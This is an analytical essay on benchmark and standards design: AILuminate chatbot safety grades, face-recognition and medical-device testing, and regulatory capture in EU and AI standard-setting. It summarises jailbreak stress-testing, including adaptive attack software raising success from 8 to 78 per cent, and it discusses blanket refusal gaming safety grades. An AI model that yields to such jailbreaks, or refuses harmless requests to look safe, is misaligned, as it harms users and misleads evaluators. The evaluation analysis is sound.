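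The reference could change quickly. In the English results of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, Google's Gemma 2 9b is rated Very Good and the other small open models are rated Good or worse. If the reference came from these models, Gemma violated the standard at most half as often as the reference did. If one more small model beat Gemma, Gemma would become the reference. The old reference system would then have at least twice the new reference's violation rate, and its grade would drop from Good to Fair or Poor.

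Ghosh and colleagues intend this, because they want expectations to rise as the technology improves. With relative grades, people also don't have to agree on how many harmful answers are acceptable, and the scale stays useful when scores bunch together. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1 on HELM Safety, another suite of tests. These differences may be too small to mean much. A protocol could keep both advantages by printing the percentage of violating answers and the version of the reference next to the grade.

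Ghosh and colleagues also argue that relative grading largely cancels the scorer's tendency to flag safe answers, because that tendency inflates the reference's score too. This is only partly right. An error that adds about the same amount to both scores leaves the difference between them nearly intact, as with the two window declarations that both omitted 10 kg, but it changes their ratio. A scorer that catches every unsafe answer but also flags 2 per cent of the safe ones would have this effect.

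| | True rate | Rate after scoring | Grade on true rates | Grade after scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 1% | 2.98% | | |
| System X | 3% | 4.94% | Poor (3 times) | Fair (1.7 times) |
| System Y | 0% | 2.00% | Excellent | Good (0.7 times) |

The false alarms pull every ratio towards 1. A perfect system gets the same grade as an average one, and a system that violates the standard three times as often as the reference does not get the lowest grade. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* notes that no system has been graded Excellent in the ordinary safety test or the test under attack. If the real false alarm rate is close to the invented one, the scorer's false alarms alone would keep any system from earning that grade.

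Grades for individual hazards are even less certain, because each is based on only 1,000 prompts. If the reference fails on 10 of them, a system that fails on 14 is Good and one that fails on 15 is Fair. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a result's margin of error can span more than one grade.

The overall grade can also hide a hazard that matters to a particular buyer. It counts all prompts equally, so a chatbot that fails on 120 of the 1,000 self-harm prompts and no others has an overall failure rate of 1 per cent, and is graded Very Good if the reference's rate is 2 per cent. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard, which a clinic would need to check.

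Any overall score involves such a choice of weights. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, tested how ten models affect users' learning, health and relationships over 48,540 simulated multi-turn conversations. The models' ranking changed with the weights. The project publishes an "AI Nutrition Label" that lets readers trace each overall score back to 809 separate measures. This is closer to an EPD, which lists its indicators without adding them up.

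### AILuminate's results

The English results cover 15 systems. Four are rated Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. The Poor system is OLMo, an older research model that MLCommons included as a control. All 15 date from 2024, and developers have since replaced most of them, so the list would give little help to a buyer choosing among this year's chatbots. In June 2026 MLCommons still listed version 1.0 as the current safety test, with public results in English and French.

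The results illustrate the system boundary, since two models from the French company Mistral are rated Fair on their own and Good with a filter that checks their output. OECD's *AILuminate benchmark v1.0*, an entry in a catalogue of AI tools, confirms that the test accepts both bare models and systems with filters. The results show the two versions of each Mistral model separately, as a category protocol needs to.

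Stanford HAI's report lists the filtered version of Mistral Large as Very Good, one grade higher than MLCommons' page does. MLCommons updates its published results when it finds problems, which may explain the difference. Safety grades on a web page that changes need a registration number and a date of issue, as environmental product declarations have, so that two readers can check whether they have the same version.

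MLCommons requires the system a developer advertises to have the same weights, instructions and safety features as the one it tested. Anyone who adds new instructions must present the result as an untested system, so a hospital that did this to build a chatbot could not claim the underlying model's grade for it. Developers must state the version of the benchmark and describe results from withdrawn versions as obsolete, whereas an EPD stays valid after its category rules change. Breaking the MLCommons rules can lead to a permanent ban.

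The ordinary AILuminate test does not cover determined attackers, but a second one does. It gives each system the ordinary prompts and then a fixed set of jailbreaks, such as role-play and requests in code, and uses the same scorer for both. The difference between the two scores is called the "resilience gap". MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that, under attack, the average safety score of 39 text models fell by 19.81 percentage points, 35 of the models dropped to a lower grade, and none kept its ordinary score.

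Buyers cannot use these results directly, because MLCommons has removed the names of the systems while the test is in draft. It planned to release a full version of the test in the first quarter of 2026. In February it instead published a way of classifying attacks by how they work, which MLCommons (2026) said was "not a Benchmark release". In June the test was still the 0.5 draft.

One reason for the delay may be that the hostile user is the hardest item in the table to fix. Ghosh and colleagues describe a pilot by the company PRISM Eval, whose software rewrites an attack after seeing how the system responds. The success rate rose from 8 to 78 per cent in fewer than five rewrites. Techniques that beat one system were often less effective against another, so a fixed list of attacks, though easy to repeat, favours developers who happen to have defended against those attacks. An adaptive attacker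 is fairer in one sense but harder to standardise, since every system faces different prompts.

A protocol could hold the effort constant and let the prompts vary, for example by testing every system with the same attacking software and up to 100 attempts per request. Ulurmak and Kurban similarly recommend that developers report success rates at numbers of attempts they set in advance. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission, proposes cheap automated tests for all models and more expensive tests only for those above a capability threshold or intended for high-risk settings. Vanschoren is one of AILuminate's chairs but warns that expert attackers may get around any fixed benchmark.

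MLCommons also announced an assurance programme in February 2026, with backing from KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. It is to include a testing service for developers and a risk label for non-specialists, and it will adapt the benchmarks to regions and industries. That adaptation would bring AILuminate closer to what a hospital needs, because the present version puts every general-purpose chatbot in a single category.

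The programme is meant to fit beneath international standards, much as category rules fit beneath ISO 14025. MLCommons says that ISO sets objectives and benchmark organisations turn them into measurements. MLCommons also contributes to ISO/IEC 42119-8, a draft standard on what makes a good benchmark, which would be the AI counterpart of ISO's specification for writing category rules.

### Rules for one type of medical device

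The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already writes legally binding test requirements for narrow categories of AI product. When a company submits a low- or moderate-risk device of a new type, the agency can create a category for it and write "special controls" that later devices of that type must also meet.

The FDA did this in 2018 for IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic eye disease. The resulting rule for retinal diagnostic software requires clinical tests under the conditions in which people will actually use the device. The maker has to report four figures, each with a confidence interval:

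- sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the software detects
- specificity, the share of healthy patients whom it clears
- the share of positive results that are correct
- the share of negative results that are correct

The maker must also test how much results vary with the camera and its operator, and record how large a technical change would have to be to affect safety. This threshold determines whether results remain valid for a new version, whereas AILuminate treats a changed system as untested.

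A neighbouring rule, for software that moves urgent scans up a radiologist's list, requires enough test cases from each important group of patients to estimate performance in that group. The FDA thus fixes the unit, the boundary and the measures, but each maker runs its own study on its own patients. The published rule sets no pass mark for sensitivity.

In separate trials, IDx-DR caught about 87 per cent of patients with more than mild disease, and its competitor EyeArt, which the FDA cleared in 2020, caught about 96 per cent. This does not establish that EyeArt is better, because sensitivity, the share of patients with disease that the software catches, depends on how ill the patients are. Software that catches 95 per cent of severe cases and 75 per cent of moderate ones would have a sensitivity of 85 per cent in a trial where half the patients with disease are severe cases, and 91 per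 cent in one where four fifths are.

Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021), in *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, ran seven algorithms from five companies on the same retinal images from nearly 24,000 American veterans. Sensitivity ranged from 51 to 86 per cent. The study kept the companies anonymous, so a clinic could not use it to choose a product, but it showed large differences among the products, which separate trials would have left uncertain.

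The FDA has to decide whether each device is safe and effective enough to sell, and it can do that from separate trials whose results aren't comparable. But a buyer choosing between two approved devices needs comparable results.

### One laboratory, the same faces

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, has tested face recognition software since 2000 and answers the buyer's question more directly. Developers anywhere can send NIST their compiled software, which NIST runs on millions of photographs from sources such as visa applications and police records. Because NIST runs the software on its own computers, developers never see the photographs, and the images don't leak the way AILuminate's prompts can.

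NIST also fixes something that most chatbot tests leave open. Face recognition software makes two kinds of error. It can match photographs of two different people, or fail to match two photographs of the same person. A developer can always reduce one kind by accepting more of the other. Consider two invented products at their makers' chosen settings:

| | Different people matched | Same person rejected |
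| --- | --- | --- |
| Product A | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% |
| Product B | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |

This table doesn't show which product is better. NIST adjusts each product until both wrongly match different people equally often, for example once in a million comparisons, and then compares how often each rejects the right person. If A's rejections rise to 2 per cent at that setting, B is better for a buyer who needs false matches to be that rare.

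Chatbots have a similar trade-off between harmful answers and needless refusals. A program that replies "I can't help with that" to everything would never violate AILuminate's standard, so it would qualify as Excellent. MLCommons discourages developers from raising their scores through blanket refusals on the tested topics, but the AILuminate grade does not measure refusals of harmless requests. A category protocol for scribes or health chatbots could follow NIST and compare harmful answers among products that refuse no more than, say, 2 per cent of harmless requests.

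Because NIST held everything else constant, it could detect differences that vendors had not reported. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers and found that many wrongly matched images of different people 10 to 100 times more often in some demographic groups than in others. The most accurate algorithms tended to have smaller differences between groups.

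NIST's tests leave out most of what surrounds the software. A police force may use poor cameras, choose a looser setting than NIST did, or let an officer overrule the result. NIST does not certify products, and a company may sell a different version from the one it submitted. In the terms of the opening table, NIST draws its system boundary around the algorithm, and its results are more like figures per declared unit of cement than figures per functional unit of wall.

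Running such a laboratory for chatbots would be harder. NIST can check a face match against the person's known identity, but there is no such record of whether an answer about surveillance cameras is harmful. Developers of leading models are also unlikely to hand over models that make up most of their companies' value, although a laboratory could test the models remotely and accept some risk of leaks.

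### Disclosure without a shared test

Another approach leaves the test to the developer and standardises how the results are reported. STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), covers benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The team consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies, and provided a three-page template.

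STREAM asks developers to explain what threat a test relates to, how they built and graded it, and how hard they tried to bring out the model's full ability. It also asks them to report the model's results and their uncertainty, compare the results with a human baseline, and say how the results affected their conclusions.

Two developers can follow STREAM fully and still publish results that nobody can compare. One might give its model 100 multiple-choice questions, while the other asks for written laboratory plans that biologists then grade. Because both followed STREAM, a reader can see the mismatch. Most published AI results omit the settings a reader would usually need to do so. Similarly, readers can apply ISO's conditions for comparing declarations only if each declaration contains the information needed to check them.

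For chemical and biological tests, standardizing only the report may be the best available option, because publishing the questions could help someone build a weapon and developers worry about different threats. Both reasons are weak for an ordinary product like an AI scribe.

### Scoring where no benchmark exists

Panels take time, and many buyers have to choose before anyone has written a protocol for their category. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, consider a Norwegian public agency that wants a locally run model to answer questions about public services. No Norwegian safety benchmark fits the job. The paper's software, SimpleAudit, lets the agency build a small test and apply it to each candidate model.

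The agency writes a set of scenarios. One model, the auditor, plays the user over several turns, and another, the judge, grades each conversation from 0 (a critical failure) to 4 (safe). The score is the average on a scale of 100:

score = 100 ÷ (4 × N) × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N)

Here N is the number of scenarios and s is the grade for each. The software reports the share of critical failures separately, because an average can hide them. With eight scenarios, a system that gets a 3 every time scores 75, while a system that gets seven 4s and one 0 scores 87.5 despite the critical failure.

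Gautam and colleagues have no correct answers to check the judge against, so they require the test to meet three conditions. It must distinguish a model from a copy with its refusals removed, its scores must depend more on the tested model than on the auditor or judge, and repeated runs must give consistent results.

They tried this on eight Norwegian scenarios. With the larger auditors and judges, a run of the intact model outscored a run of the altered copy at least 89 per cent of the time. Which model was tested explained more of the variation in scores (a partial η² of 0.52) than the choice of auditor (0.28) or judge (0.25). These shares can add up to more than 1 because each leaves out the variation that the other factors explain. For intact models, a single run's score was typically 8.3 points from the ten-run average, and the average of nine runs was typically 0.9 points from it.

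The choice of judge still mattered. A small judge with about 4 billion parameters gave a mild grade to 44 per cent of the conversations that the strongest judge, a GPT-5 model, had rated serious. The two largest local judges did so for about 10 per cent, and the strongest judge disagreed with its own earlier ratings 4 per cent of the time. A strict judge lowers all the candidates' scores by a similar amount, which largely disappears when the agency looks at the differences between candidates, but a different auditor can change those differences. The auditor plays the hostile user, so this is further evidence that a category protocol has to fix the effort behind an attack.

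The team then compared two models for Norwegian public services, Borealis and Gemma 3. Which one was safer depended on the type of scenario and on whether the agency looked at average scores or critical failures, so Gautam and colleagues advise against reducing the results to a ranking.

The scores are comparable only among candidates that took the same test, and changing the scenarios, auditor, judge or number of runs makes it a different test. A second agency with its own eight scenarios could not compare its results with the first agency's. If the two agencies agreed to use the same scenarios, models and settings, they would have written a small category protocol. The three checks do not prove that the scenarios reflect the dangers of real use, so people who know the service must judge that.

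## Who writes the rules, and when that amounts to capture

Two public agencies that want to share a safety test must agree on its scenarios, judge and settings. They would probably ask the companies that build chatbots for help, because those companies know the most about how the systems fail. But those companies also sell the products being tested. Panels that write the rules for environmental product declarations have the same problem, since most window experts, for example, work for window manufacturers.

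### A test for capture

Lawyers and economists call it regulatory capture when a regulated industry comes to dominate its regulator. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, quotes the economist George Stigler, who formalised the theory and thought that regulation of an industry is usually "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The article also cites Ernesto Dal Bó's much broader definition, under which capture is any process through which special interests affect what the state does. That definition would include a window maker correcting a wrong figure in a draft rule, so it doesn't distinguish harmful influence from helpful influence.

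*Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected risks of AI, defines capture more narrowly, as directing regulation away from the public interest and towards specific groups, which may be the regulated industry or another lobby. This suggests that participants have captured a category rule if it departs from the public interest, the departure favours them, and their influence caused it.

Suppose a panel is writing a protocol for medical scribes. The makers of scribes A and B sit on the panel, but the maker of scribe C does not.

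| Errors per 100 notes | Scribe A | Scribe B | Scribe C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False statements | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Important omissions | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Both together | 11 | 11 | 7 |

If the panel counts only false statements, C drops from best to worst. The rule favours A and B, and it goes against the public interest because a note that leaves out an allergy can harm a patient. It amounts to capture if A's maker argued for it until the others gave in, but not if the doctors on the panel proposed it because they could not agree on which omissions matter, though the rule would still be poor.

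Good advice can also benefit whoever gives it. A's maker might point out that some test recordings are too noisy for anyone to understand. If the panel replaces them, A's score may rise, but all the scores become more accurate, so the benefit to A's maker is no reason to reject the advice.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture also need not involve bad faith. The maker of A may sincerely believe that false statements are the more serious error. An investigator who looks only for bribes or lies will therefore miss most cases.

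The hardest part of the test is often deciding what the public interest requires. For category rules, part of the answer is comparability and validity, because buyers need scores that reflect real differences between products on something that matters. A rule that hides such a difference, or creates a false one, departs from the public interest unless there is a good reason for it, such as the cost of measuring.

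Stigler and Dal Bó wrote about the state, while most category panels are private and their rules are voluntary. The theory applies to these panels once a government relies on the results, as California does when it uses declarations to set limits on building materials. AI has rapid innovation, an industry that knows more than its regulator, and concentrated resources, all of which *Law Proofing the Future* lists as conditions that make capture more likely.

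### The European rules for clothes and shoes

The European Commission decided in 2020 that clothing and footwear needed their own Product Environmental Footprint Category Rules (PEFCR), the Commission's counterpart to product category rules. A committee, the Technical Secretariat, finished them in 2025. They combine sixteen environmental impacts into a single score. For now the score is for companies' internal use, not for labels or advertising. The rules may also support EU ecodesign law.

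*Investigation*, an article by Vandoorne and van Wijngaarden for the trade site FashionUnited, describes the committee's funding. The committee's chair came from the consultancy 2B Policy, which estimated that the work would cost 1.5 million euros. The Commission contributed 380,000 euros from a Covid-19 emergency fund, so 2B Policy asked companies and associations to pay for a vote. A vote cost 150,000 euros at first, and another 50,000 in 2024. Ten members paying the full amount would contribute 2 million euros, more than five times the Commission's share.

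The voting members included H&M, Nike, Decathlon, Inditex, which owns Zara, and two bodies representing cotton and linen and hemp respectively. They voted whenever the committee failed to reach consensus. Organisations that didn't pay could attend almost all the meetings and speak, including Ecos, a non-profit that represents environmental interests in standard-setting. Luca Boniolo of Ecos told the journalists that paying for a vote encourages members to treat participation as an investment they need to recoup.

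The wool, leather and fur sectors withdrew shortly before the end. The wool industry's international association had received a 90,000-euro discount, asked for another in 2024 and left when the committee refused. The committee's chair, Baptiste Carriere-Pradal, called the withdrawals a political move.

In 2023, before the rules were final, Consumption Research Norway's *Critical background paper on PEF for apparel and footwear* argued that the draft favoured plastic fibres. It blamed politicians' failure to decide how to compare natural and synthetic materials, and the fast fashion industry's power over the rules and the choice of data. By contrast, the European Commission's *EU introduces science-based rules to measure environmental impact of clothes and shoes* (2025) called the finished method impartial.

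### Whether the jumper proves it

Vandoorne and van Wijngaarden ran two standard jumpers through a calculator based on the rules. The polyester one scored 88.5 per cent lower than the wool one. Almost all the difference came from the raw material, because sheep take up a lot of land and emit methane. The wool jumper was also heavier.

The wool industry has two main objections. Dalena White, head of its international association, says that the wool data are twenty years old and come from New Zealand sheep bred for meat. She also says that the method gives wool no credit for biodegrading and does not penalise polyester for pollution.

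Old data alone are unlikely to explain the result. If the wool jumper scores 100, the polyester one scores 11.5. Even if the data make wool look twice as bad as it is, correcting them would lower its score only to 50, and polyester would still score 77 per cent lower. The wool jumper would need about 8.7 times as many wears as the polyester one to match it on raw materials. The missing pollution could matter more, but nobody can say how much until the method includes it.

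The case for capture also depends on who made the choices that favour synthetic fibres.

| Choice | Who made it | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights for the sixteen impacts, such as about 21% for climate and 7.9% for land use | European Commission | Counts against wool |
| Background data on wool | The Commission's prescribed database | Counts against wool, according to the wool industry |
| No impact category for microplastics | The Commission's general footprint method | Favours synthetics |
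| Range of wears a garment can receive | The committee, as part of the clothing rules | Favours short-lived garments |

The Commission, not the paying members, made most of the choices behind the jumper result. Having a vote also did not reliably lead to good scores. Linen and hemp score better than synthetics under the rules, but cotton scores worse than polyester, even though the cotton industry's body had a vote.

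The range of wears is better evidence. The rules convert a garment's quality into a number of wears, which determines how many days the impact of making it is spread over. A typical T-shirt is assigned 45 wears, and a company can adjust this to between 30 and 75. The textile expert Anton Luiken objects that a fast fashion T-shirt might actually be worn five times.

Suppose making any T-shirt causes 90 units of impact. One buyer wears a cheap shirt five times, and another wears a good one 150 times. The real impacts are 18 and 0.6 units per wear, a ratio of 30 to 1. The rules count the cheap shirt as worn at least 30 times and the good one at most 75 times, so the scores are 3 and 1.2, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. The rules remove most of the difference between the shirts from the scores, which helps companies that sell the cheap one.

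A limited range also has an innocent explanation. No verifier can check how often buyers wear a shirt, and without limits every brand could claim hundreds of wears. The rule meets two parts of the test, since it hides a real difference and favours some of the voting members. The third part, that those members' influence caused the limits, is unproven. Proving it would take a record of who proposed the limits, who objected and how the members voted.

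The committee's defenders also have a reasonable case on access. Carriere-Pradal says that everyone who applied to join was admitted. More than 250 organisations sent over 5,000 comments in the consultations of 2021 and 2024, and 2B Policy says it answered all of them. A Dutch ministry with no vote pushed hard to keep the single score away from consumers, and for now consumers do not see it. But taking part in the consultations did not give organisations a vote, and the fee determined who made the final decision on contested points.

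### Trade associations as rule-writers

In the United States, trade associations often write the category rules for their own members' products. The National Asphalt Pavement Association is also the programme operator for asphalt. The American Coatings Association has developed rules for architectural coatings, resinous floor coatings and powder coatings. It was finalising a fourth set, for coil coatings, when it published *U.S. Criteria for Product Category Rules (PCRs) to Support the Label Program*.

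These associations have the data and the engineers, and their members need the rules. The members are also competitors, so they have reason to watch one another. For example, a paint maker would notice if the draft rules favoured a rival's resin.

Competitors are less likely to object to a rule that makes all their products look better than they are. Suppose, with invented figures, that the asphalt rules leave out 5 kg of carbon dioxide per tonne from every mix. Mix X causes 60 kg but is declared at 55, and mix Y causes 50 kg but is declared at 45. The declared difference between them is still correct. But if a state sets a limit of 57 kg, X passes when it should fail. Asphalt would also look slightly better than it should in comparisons with concrete. An association's rules are therefore easier to trust for choosing among its members' products than for setting limits or choosing between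 industries.

An outside check can address this. In August 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued criteria for the category rules it would accept in a planned label for construction materials. EPA's *Improving Data Quality* lists only two sets of rules that met at least one tier of the criteria by December 2024, though the agency had evaluated several others. The two are the asphalt association's set and a Smart EPD set for cement substitutes that would not qualify until 2026.

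The criteria gave the industry a new text to influence. During the open comment period on the draft, ACA wrote to the agency asking for a clear list of the materials covered and a phased timetable. Neither request would bias a calculation, but the letter shows that an association can write the rules and also lobby the body that judges them.

### Rules without a committee

NSF, an American standards and certification body, wrote its new core rules for construction products without a seated committee. Its staff and advisers drafted the *Product Category Rule for Environmental Product Declarations*, published in February 2026, and NSF invited more than 300 interested parties to comment. Nobody paid to take part. Three outside experts gave technical feedback.

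This avoids the clothing committee's problem, because no member buys a vote. But it gives the drafting staff more power, and a programme operator has its own interest in attracting manufacturers. The figure of 300 is the number of invitations, not replies, so it does not show whether anyone outside the industry took part.

The document also seems to contain text left over from the older process. Shortly after explaining that there was no committee, it says that NSF ensured reasonable representation "among the members of the PCR committee" and that each member signed a statement about conflicts of interest. A reader can't tell whether these assurances cover the three reviewers, the advisers or nobody.

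The new rules leave less room for influence than a full set would, because many sections adopt the international standard, ISO 21930, with additions. The more contentious choices will come in the narrower rules for each product group, which NSF calls Part B. Those rules may determine, for example, whether a declaration must cover disposal. NSF requires a Part B before purchasers can use declarations for procurement, so manufacturers have more reason to influence that stage.

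### Who writes AI benchmarks

AILuminate comes from a working group that anyone may join. Ghosh and colleagues report that its members were mainly researchers and engineers. They also report that the group worked in eight streams under volunteer leaders and made design decisions by consensus. The MLCommons board has a balance of members from universities, small companies and large ones. MLCommons falls under 501(c)(6), the American tax category for business leagues.

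Of the paper's 22 main authors, four worked for Nvidia, Meta or Google DeepMind, five for MLCommons itself and three at universities. The group's three chairs came from Google, Stanford and the Eindhoven University of Technology. Contributors included two people from a Stanford laboratory for mental health and one from the European Commission's AI Office. The listed affiliations include no consumer association, patient group or trade union.

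Some of the group's rules are convenient for developers. An answer that gives dangerous medical advice can pass if it carries a disclaimer. A hospital would call this a departure from the public interest, and it spares developers some failures. But it also means that the people who label answers don't have to judge medical facts, which most of them couldn't do. Other choices hurt developers, such as using a scorer that flags many safe answers as unsafe. The group's membership is a reason to examine its rules closely, but it can't show why the group chose them.

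### Europe's committee on AI standards

More depends on Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which writes standards for the EU AI Act. Two private European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set it up in 2021. Once the European Commission approves one of its standards and cites it in the EU's official journal, a company that follows the standard counts as complying with the corresponding part of the law.

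*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that the EU AI Act relies on industry-led standards and codes unusually heavily, even for European product law. Industry can also influence the standards from outside the European committee, JTC 21. According to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025), JTC 21 can adopt texts directly from ISO/IEC, whose own AI committee has been writing standards since 2018.

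The make-up of JTC 21 is disputed. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported that the vast majority of those involved represented the AI industry. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, published a count in *Bias baked in* (January 2025). According to Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (2025), the group found 143 members, of whom 54 came from companies and 24 from consultancies, together 55 per cent. In questions it sent to the European Commission (2025), the group put academics at 16 per cent and civil society at 9 per cent.

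The Commission later cited a questionnaire by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness. The questionnaire found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

The two counts may differ mainly in how they classify consultants. By the campaign group's figures, 38 per cent of members came directly from companies and 17 per cent from consultancies. If consultants could describe themselves as independent in the questionnaire, the share from outside industry would be 62 per cent. Outsiders cannot find out whether a consultant is working for a large AI developer, a small one or nobody. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct restricts members from revealing one another's affiliations.

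Corporate Europe Observatory asked for affiliations and minutes to be made public and for consultants to name their clients. It then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's institutions. In the letter opening the inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman noted that the standards involve "broader discretionary choices" about safety and rights as well as technical ones.

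In its reply, the European Commission refused to extend the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to standards committees. Those rules would exclude anyone who works for a provider of AI systems, and the committee would lose much of the expertise it needs. The Commission also argued that companies are the main users of the standards. The argument for keeping companies in is sound, but it doesn't explain why their names must stay private. For that, the Commission cited the standards bodies' commercial interests and internal rules.

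The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps. The decision concerned the Commission's conduct, not whether the eventual standards will favour the companies that helped write them. Nobody can judge that before seeing the final texts and some products that follow them.

White and Larsson (2025), who study AI standards at Lund University, caution against treating industry as a single bloc. In their account, standards come from conflict and compromise and do not necessarily serve one cause. For instance, a small company may want a simpler standard than a large one does because it has fewer people to handle the paperwork.

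### Two companies and a yardstick

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in public about how to measure the capability of AI models. Capability is not safety, but a category panel faces a similar question when it picks a unit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The evaluator shows it a passage piece by piece and records the probability p that it gave to each piece that actually came next:

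loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in four has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower values of both are better. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measures, and would cross a limit only after their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone.

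Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to cooperate, but listed drawbacks to using the measure as a limit. The measure covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. Kaplan also thinks that companies could easily game the limit, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

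Each company has a stake in the answer. A limit on perplexity would restrain a company that relies on better pretraining more than one that relies on reinforcement learning. To say which companies would gain, an outsider would need to know how much of each one's progress comes from each stage, and developers rarely publish such figures. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledged in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that publishing its curve also had a downside for OpenAI, because competitors can now see where it stands.

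Kaplan's objection is easier to check than the motives behind it. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* examined reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on an index of general capability still rose 52 per cent as fast as they did at the frontier of such models, with a margin from 35 to 75 per cent. A limit on perplexity would therefore slow progress by about half at most, if the finding holds for the leading companies' private models, which Ivanov considers uncertain. So Kaplan is at least partly right, whatever Anthropic stands to gain.

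Perplexity would also need a protocol before anyone could compare two companies' figures, because models divide text into pieces in different ways. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 400, but one divides it into 250 pieces and the other into 200. Their average losses are 1.6 and 2.0, so their perplexities are about 5.0 and 7.4. The companies would have to agree on the passages and on a common unit, such as loss per character. This is the declared unit problem again, and in this case the experts who understand it best work for the companies that the limit would bind.

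### Policy choices inside technical rules

Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that companies gain authority by describing their evaluations as if they were standards. NIST defines a standard as an agreed way of carrying out a technical process, developed by experts and usually approved by a recognised body. In most fields, people first agree on a standard and then use evaluations to check whether products meet it. In AI, Abdu and Jacobs say, evaluations come first and take the place of the agreement.

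They think this hides political decisions. Somebody has to choose whose safety counts, which harms matter and which languages and social groups to include, but once the choice becomes a percentage, it looks like a measurement. For example, a developer who sets a scorer's threshold so that only the two worst grades count as failures has decided how much harm is acceptable, but the published report shows only a failure rate. Similarly, a weight of 21 per cent for climate is a judgement about what matters, though the Commission at least made it as a public authority.

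Abdu and Jacobs support the argument mainly with public statements. In one, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the US Senate that AI testing was much less mature than testing for cars and aeroplanes, and asked for money to improve measurement. They read his testimony as an argument for delaying regulation and putting industry's experts at the centre. That is a fair reading of what Anthropic could gain from the claim that testing was immature, but the evidence on judge models and prompt sets suggests that the claim was true.

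Their claim that people build AI evaluations without deliberation, through ad hoc releases, also fits some evaluations better than others. AILuminate, for example, had a written standard, an open working group and a consensus process. Its rule on disclaimers shows that such a process can still produce a questionable policy choice.

Abdu and Jacobs do not think that making evaluations more like standards would solve the problem, because the extra authority could hide the politics better. This is a serious objection to category protocols, since a hospital may trust a poor test with a registration number and a committee's approval more than a developer's own report, and so be more misled by it. Whether the objection can be answered depends on whether the panel publishes its reasons. Critics can at least challenge a written protocol, as the wool industry did, whereas developers working without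 one make the same choices alone and often leave them out of their reports.

Abdu and Jacobs recommend agreeing on the standard before building the evaluation. They also want experts in the relevant harms, and the people affected by AI systems, to help define what the evaluation measures. For medical scribes, doctors and patients would decide which omissions count before any maker proposes a scorer.

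### Remedies and what they have changed

The EU gives an average of about 4.2 million euros a year to four organisations that represent consumers, the environment, trade unions and small businesses in standard-setting of all kinds. With this support, the small business group leads JTC 21's working group on risk management, the trade unions lead its task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer group has experts in every working group. Ecos, the environmental group, mostly watches. The Commission acknowledges that long procedures, travel and staff costs, and a lack of specialist skills still hold such organisations back.

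Ecos's grants for all its work on standards average about 833,000 euros a year, so buying a committee vote on the clothing rules would have taken nearly a quarter of one year's grant. Public funding for the committee would remove that barrier, and the shortfall was small, about 1.1 million euros by 2B Policy's estimate. In June 2025, even the industry association EURATEX called for a revamped governance framework in its *Final launch event of the PEFCR* (2025).

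Open consultation is the most common remedy, and its effect is hard to measure. The clothing committee answered more than 5,000 comments, but that doesn't show how many of them changed the rules. After the second consultation, the European federation of leather tanners still complained that the rules ignored durability. A panel could make the effect easier to see by publishing each comment beside the relevant text before and after revision.

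Public bodies that can refuse a rule have had a clearer effect. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed every draft standard for the AI Act and found problems, such as technical requirements at the wrong level of detail. The Commission also examined ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and ruled that it could not satisfy the Act's requirement for a quality management system because its concept of risk differs from the Act's. This kept companies from using an existing standard as a shortcut to comply with that part of the law. EPA's criteria also had some effect, since NSF lists them among the references in its 2026 rules.

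Such a review works only if the public body has its own experts, and it does not cover every choice. The Commission says it may check whether a standard fulfils the law but may not interfere in its technical content. A threshold or a scorer's instructions could be treated as technical content even when they determine how much harm is acceptable.

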